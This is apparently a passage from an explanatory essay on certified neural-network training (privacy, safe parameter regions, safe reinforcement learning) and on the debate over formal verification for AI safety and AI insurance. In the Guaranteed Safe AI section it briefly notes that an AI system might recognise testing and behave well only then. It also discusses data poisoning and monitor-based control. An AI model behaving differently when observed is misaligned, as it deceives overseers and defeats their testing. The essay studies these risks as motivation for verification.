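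Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, extend this from classification to numerical predictions, including cases where nobody knows in advance how far one person's data could move the output. They also apply it to training. The usual private training method, DP-SGD, adds noise to each update in proportion to the clipping limit. Their method instead uses interval bounds to calculate how much one example could change the update and scales the noise to that amount. At small values of ε it clearly outperformed DP-SGD on digits and film reviews, but both methods used the same batch size and learning rate, which may not have been the best settings for DP-SGD. They acknowledge that their bounds apply to a narrower range of models than other private training methods do.

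### Certifying a region of weights once

A company that updates a certified model would normally have to certify it again. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing a certified parameter region, a set of weight values all proved to meet a specification. The paper calls this region a locally invariant domain. In the earlier one-weight BNN example, [0.6, 1.4] is such a region. If later training produces a weight of 1.7, the developer sets it to 1.4, and the specification still holds. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training algorithm, so it holds even if the data is malicious. The paper notes that American medical regulators allow pre-planned updates to a model if the developer can show in advance that they are safe.

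To find a large region, they start with the trained weights and widen the interval around each one for as long as IBP can prove the specification, which is a minimum accuracy on the original task. They can only measure accuracy on a sample, so the guarantee includes a statistical margin. With 2,000 held-out examples and 99% confidence, for instance, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points.

The largest region is not always the most useful one. Uncertainty in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so IBP works only with tiny intervals there, and the early layers of a deep network can end up effectively frozen. The authors also found that their procedure tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output. In one test, a network learned one pair of digits, received a certified region, and then reached only 20% accuracy on a second pair. Using a sample of the second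 pair to decide which weights should stay free raised that accuracy to 73%, but this only helps a developer who knows in advance what the next update is for.

Computing time was less of a problem. Training on two digit tasks took 16 seconds without the certificate and 43 seconds with it, including 13 seconds to compute the region.

### Regions of safe behaviour

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. An engineer supplies a rule that marks actions as unsafe in particular states, such as stepping towards a hole when next to it. A state is critical if at least one action there is unsafe. The method lists all the critical states and looks for a region of weights in which the agent's preferred action is safe in every critical state.

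The preferred action is the one with the highest probability, and IBP cannot easily optimise a yes-or-no test of whether that action is safe. The authors therefore require the total probability of the safe actions to exceed a threshold, which is 2/3 when there are two safe actions. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the preferred action must be safe.

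They tested this in Frozen Lake, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained ten agents on one layout, then fine-tuned them on another with the holes in different places. The standard regulariser in the comparison discourages changes to weights that mattered for the old task but does not prevent them.

| Method of fine-tuning | Safe trajectories on the old layout | Critical states with a safe action on the old layout | Success on the new layout |
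|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 88% | 100% |
| With a standard regulariser | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| With a certified region | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this test, the certificate preserved safety without reducing performance on the new task. It does not guarantee that an agent keeps its old skills. One of the ten certified agents stayed safe on the old layout but no longer reached the goal. The certificate also does not guarantee that the region contains a good policy for the new task. On an 8-by-8 grid, success on the new layout fell to 88%, compared with 100% for the uncertified methods.

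A second game, Poisoned Apple, directly supports Wicker's argument about tests. After fine-tuning, the uncertified agents never ate a poisoned apple in any observed trajectory on the old task, but their preferred action was unsafe in about 7% of critical states. The trajectories did not reveal this fault, which would matter if an agent started somewhere else or something pushed it off course.

Checking a finished agent in every critical state is enough to find this fault without IBP, because the game has a finite list of those states. The certificate is useful because it rules out such faults in advance for every agent in the region, so nobody has to repeat the check after each update.

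The method currently works only when a program can list every possible state, which excludes most robots and vehicles unless engineers divide the machine's surroundings into a finite set of cells. It also assumes that the agent always takes its preferred action, never a random one. Anisimov and colleagues add that IBP may make the regions too small to be useful in larger networks.

### From training bounds to performance on new data

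Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use AGT to bound the gap between training and deployment. Their argument relies on stability. If replacing one training example would barely change a model's errors, the model cannot have depended much on that example, so it should do about as well on new data as on its training data.

AGT can bound the effect of a replacement in the dataset at hand, but a claim about deployment has to cover other datasets from the same source. The analysis therefore also bounds the effect of many replacements at once, applies a discount that grows with the number of replacements, and multiplies the result by a correction factor. With the default setting and 95% confidence, this factor is about 3.9, regardless of the dataset's size.

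The reported bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods. On a synthetic dataset, a competing numerical estimate repeatedly fell below the true gap, so it was not a valid upper bound. The largest systems tested were hate speech classifiers built on three small language models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The language models turned each post into a list of numbers, and the certificate covered only the classification head, which used those numbers to assign the post to one of two classes.

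These bounds can also become vacuous as networks get deeper or training gets longer, and computing them takes a constant multiple of the ordinary training time. The authors warn that tuning a model to improve its certificate may make it easier to verify without making it perform better on new data.

### Do the replies meet the scalability objection?

The table gives the size of what each certificate covers. The counts of weights are approximate and follow from the sizes of the layers.

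| Work | Task | Part covered | Part left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosnin and colleagues | Electricity use | Whole network, 50 hidden units (650 weights) | None |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Digits | Linear model on 32 features (330 weights) | Reduction of images to 32 features |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Retinal scans | Final dense layer | Two convolutional layers |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Steering a car | Dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units | Convolutional layers |
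| Sosnin and colleagues | Film reviews | Network with 100 hidden units (77,000 weights) | GPT-2, which supplies its inputs |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Digits | Whole network, two convolutional layers of 8 channels and a dense layer | None |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Photographs | Final classifier | Rest of an 18-layer network |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Hate speech, sentiment | One linear layer | Language models that supply its inputs |
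| Anisimov and colleagues | Frozen Lake | Whole network, two layers of 64 units (5,600 weights) | None |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Poisoned Apple | Whole network, two layers of 256 units (73,000 weights) | None |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker | Hate speech | Classification head | Language models of about 1 to 2 billion weights |

Accepting incomplete bounds largely answers the common objection that the proofs take too much computation. Sosnin and colleagues report that AGT usually less than doubles the running time of training. The harder problem is that incomplete bounds become less informative as networks grow. More computing power will not fix this unless it is used for tighter methods, and the exact ones are already slow with ten parameters. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker expect their bounds to improve as methods for propagating them improve. That is reasonable, but the largest network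 in the table that is covered in full has only about 73,000 weights, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in a small language model.

Reusing a region saves repeated work, which helps when a model changes often. The first certificate is no easier to obtain, because IBP still has to bound the whole region.

Of the replies, certifying only part of a model comes closest to covering current systems, and whether it is adequate depends on the specification. If a hospital trusts a public model and worries only about the privacy of the patients whose scans it uses for fine-tuning, a certificate for the fine-tuned layer addresses that risk, because no other part of the model was trained on those scans. The certificate doesn't help if someone poisoned the public model's training data. It also doesn't cover small changes to an input, because these pass through the uncertified layers first. For the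 hate-speech classifiers, the guarantees cover the label that the head gives to a post, but not any text the language model might write.

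## Where Wicker stands in the debate on formal verification for AI safety

"Formal verification for AI" can refer to proofs about a neural network, about ordinary software or about the world. Suppose, for example, that a self-driving car has a network that processes camera images and reports any obstacle within 50 metres, and a handwritten program that then applies the brakes.

A proof about the network might show that it still reports the obstacle if every pixel in a given image changes by up to 1/255. Wicker works on proofs of this kind, and on proofs about the training that produced the network. A proof about the software might show that the braking program never crashes and always brakes when the network reports an obstacle. A proof about the world would show that the car stops before it hits anything, which also depends on physics. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows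 by 6 metres per second each second stops in about 33 metres. On ice it might slow by only 3 metres per second each second and need about 67 metres. A proof that assumed the faster braking would still be mathematically valid, but the car could hit the obstacle on ice.

Much of the dispute over formal verification for AI safety concerns proofs about the world, so the usual objections apply only partly to Wicker's work.

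### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees. Wicker did not co-author the paper. Such a guarantee has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

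The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of such a bound if the estimate converges with more computation.

They share Wicker's premise that a system can pass its tests and still fail, and add reasons that have little to do with adversarial examples. A self-driving car's million safe miles are weaker evidence of safety if human drivers later become more aggressive around such cars. An AI system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A certificate would catch this second problem if its stated set of inputs included those the system meets in use.

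| Component | Guaranteed Safe AI | Wicker's certificates | What his certificates assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Every effect of the AI that matters for safety | Usually a set of inputs or of changes to training data | The set includes what happens in use |
| Specification | Acceptable effects on the world | Safe outputs, a minimum accuracy or permitted actions | Somebody has written down the right requirement |
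| Verifier | A proof, a bound or a converging estimate | Mostly sound bounds from IBP and related methods | Access to the weights and a correct implementation |

Wicker's work overlaps most with the world-model proposal in the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to overestimate an AI system's possible effects where it cannot be exact, much as interval bound propagation (IBP) overestimates a network's possible outputs. IBP's bounds provably contain every possible output because the verifier has access to every weight. Nobody has a similarly complete description of the world, so only evidence can show whether a world model's overestimate is wide enough.

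Wicker's work on reach-avoid control comes closest to the full proposal, because its BNN serves as the world model and the certificate is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely. If the BNN's training data included no icy roads, that bound may be badly wrong on ice.

Max Tegmark, one of the 17 authors, draws a much stronger policy conclusion in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He argues that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Wicker objects to unproven deployment only in safety-critical settings, and he is making an engineering judgement rather than proposing a law.

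### The change of course at Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has run the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the AI does.

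In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, its director, Nora Ammann, gives up on the gatekeeper as a goal because timely international agreement has become less likely. AI had also progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and control systems that come with proofs. It starts with cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme showed that verified components could withstand sustained attacks, even on a manned helicopter.

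Wicker's methods would fit into part of this plan. Ammann wants tools that can handle neural controllers, and the certificates she lists include abstract interpretation, the family of methods to which IBP belongs. Her specifications are broader than his and include, for example, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

Her plan also includes a way to rely less on the network. Engineers could certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together as one system. If a radar monitor can trigger the brakes regardless of the camera network's output, the car may avoid obstacles without a certificate for the network. This works only if the monitor can detect the danger independently. Radar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it would not catch the error if the network classified a red light as green. Certificates for networks matter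 most in cases like this, where no simpler component can check the network's output.

### Harms that nobody can specify

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. One of his examples is misinformation. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will put an answer in a private email or a political speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Deception and misuse are hard to model for the same reason, since identical words can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives them and why.

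Dickson also considers a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A reader's reply posted with the essay objects that the actual proposals are narrower. For example, one might prove that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens, which requires no simulation of a body. The correction is fair, but such a proof covers only a list of known pathogens rather than everything harmful, so it would not cover a new one.

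Some software requirements are equally hard to write down. A programmer can specify that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Specifying that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database is far harder, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications or a distribution over them. That helps if the specifications have different flaws, but not if they all omit the same harm.

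Wicker's definitions suggest he could reply that he claims to exclude only failures somebody has specified, so a harm that nobody can specify is not a counterexample. His claim would then remain true but would not cover deception or most misuse, and users may not notice this restriction when a developer calls a system "certified". Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal verification for human-centred trust in AI*, warns that technical correctness without human understanding risks becoming "certification theatre". A developer could reduce that risk by stating the input set and the specification wherever the certificate appears.

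### Proofs about a model of the world

Even with a good specification, the world may not behave as the model assumes. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson points out that the tool ruled out certain faults in the software but did not guarantee that the landing would succeed or that the computer's circuits would work. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, according to one analysis. If proofs had removed all of that risk and nothing else had changed, about 40% of missions would still have failed.

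Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection to Guaranteed Safe AI in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dickson accepts that models of bridges and vehicles are useful, but calls their results estimates, not guarantees. He says advocates mostly want guarantees of zero failures, but this overstates the position of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows bounds on probability and even converging estimates. Still, any bound calculated from a wrong model can be wrong too.

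Defenders of the approach answer that engineers can design systems to be easier to verify, instead of taking existing systems as they are. If the designers of the car assume that it may slow by only 3 metres per second each second, they can limit its speed to 17 metres per second. It then stops in about 48 metres, even on the icy road from the earlier example. The car is slower, but the proof depends on a weaker assumption, though that assumption would still be false on worse ice.

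Proofs about networks avoid much of this objection because a network is already a mathematical object. Hatfield-Dodds points out that computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the network that actually runs. He calls the conclusions of such a proof "completely irrelevant", which goes too far. In the small network worked by hand, rounding errors of a millionth would not threaten a guaranteed margin of 0.6, though they could matter if the margin were close to zero. A verifier can also allow for these errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

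It is harder to know whether a certificate belongs to the network in use. A hospital that holds the weights can rerun IBP, but someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which model is answering. Dickson concludes that guarantees about deployed systems would need continual physical inspection. Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, discusses cryptographic methods a company could use to prove that it ran a stated computation, but notes that they scale poorly. Ammann lists the same problem among her programme's open challenges.

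The choice of input set also depends on assumptions about the world. A certificate for changes of up to 2/255 holds for those changes, but nobody can prove by arithmetic that dirt, fog or an attacker will stay within that limit.

### How much of safety is robustness to small changes?

Szyller favours formal guarantees over tests, but writes that certified distances are "still tiny for anything complex" and that certificates for small pixel changes do not cover rotations or shifts in colour.

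A rotation that a driver would barely notice can be a large change by this measure. If it moves the edge of a black digit on a speed sign by one pixel, a white pixel can turn black, which is a change of 255/255 when the limit is 2/255. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the rotated sign, even though a person would read it the same way.

Wicker's definition of robustness can cover more than small pixel changes. For example, the set T could contain every image that results from rotating a sign by up to five degrees. The calculation is difficult because the simplest box around those images would let each pixel near an edge take almost any value between black and white, independently of the others. The box would contain many images that are not rotated signs, and IBP would probably fail to certify it. A useful certificate would need a tighter description of the set.

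His later work also covers poisoned data, deletion requests, privacy and model updates, so his case is broader than robustness to small input changes. But each certificate still depends on somebody setting limits in advance, such as a number of corrupted records or a list of unsafe actions, and none can show that the network has the right task.

### Why cheaper software proofs do not certify networks

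A major argument against verifying ordinary software has long been that proofs take a lot of work to write. Specialists needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann writes that verification has scaled poorly to larger systems, and expects AI tools to change this.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) also expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper. A language model may write nonsense, but a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model can try again. Users therefore need to trust the checker rather than the model, but they also need to read what the proof establishes. For instance, a proof that a library never crashes with a memory error does not show that the library does everything its users want.

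The same method can prove that the program running a neural network multiplies and adds numbers correctly. But that proof holds whatever the weights are, so it covers both a network that recognises a red light and one that runs on the same program but classifies the light as green. A verifier has to reason about the weights to tell the two networks apart.

The main obstacles to verifying networks are that IBP's bounds become loose as networks grow and that many tasks have no precise specification. A shortage of people to write proofs matters less, because IBP already produces its proofs automatically. An AI system might help by inventing tighter methods, but producing more proofs with the existing ones would not solve either problem.

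Software proofs that are easy to produce could still support Wicker's work, though this is an inference. A certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes it, and the faulty attacks on BNNs showed how easily errors can enter research code. A machine-checked proof that a verifier is sound would remove one assumption behind its certificates.

Tegmark describes another connection between the two kinds of proof. His group trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program that did the same thing, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers the extracted program, which can then replace the network. Unlike addition, however, reading a medical scan has no exact specification to prove a program against.

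### *Insuring AI* and the evidence insurers want

The closest Wicker has come to a policy position is *Insuring AI*, a September 2025 paper he wrote with Szpruch, Orfanoudaki, Maple, Bengio, Lam and Detyniecki. It is about how underwriters, who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price, can deal with AI. The difficulties include a lack of historical data and how quickly models and their risks change. Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but a shared co-author does not show that Wicker supports that proposal.

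Its lead author, the mathematician Lukasz Szpruch, argues with Schneider in *The New Frontier* that underwriters should require good governance, documented design choices, demanding tests and continuous monitoring. The tests include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Companies with better evidence would pay lower premiums. All of this evidence is empirical or organisational, and they do not ask for formal proof.

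*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which Szpruch wrote with many others, likewise recommends using performance test scores to help set prices. Carsten Maple, another co-author of *Insuring AI*, seems more open to proofs. In the University of Warwick's *Partnership to develop insurance for AI risks*, he describes plans to develop "guarantees on security, privacy, fairness and resilience of AI" and study how they could affect premiums, though he does not say that the guarantees must be formal. Wicker's co-authors thus rely mainly on empirical evidence when they write about insurance, but their other texts do not show what Wicker himself would want an insurer to accept.

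Szpruch's account of cyber insurance suggests that certificates could be useful to insurers. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) reports that Szpruch told a panel that insurers had often relied on superficial surveys and that customers chose insurers who asked fewer questions. Even 15 to 20 years of data on cyber incidents had limited predictive value because the threats changed quickly. He fears that AI assurance could also become box-ticking. A certificate against data poisoning does not depend on past attacks, and an insurer with access to the weights and training data could recompute it instead of trusting a questionnaire.

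Certified parameter regions could also help with frequent updates. Schneider and Szpruch want every modification to trigger a review of its effects. If an update stays inside the region, reviewers can skip rechecking the certified specification and concentrate on everything else.

But an insurer has to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, and a certificate usually provides neither figure. Suppose an insurer expects a hospital's AI system to cause £100,000 of losses a year, of which £5,000 would come from poisoned training data. A certificate that ruled out all the poisoning losses would justify cutting the annual premium by about £5,000. The insurer would still need tests, monitoring and incident reports to price the other £95,000.
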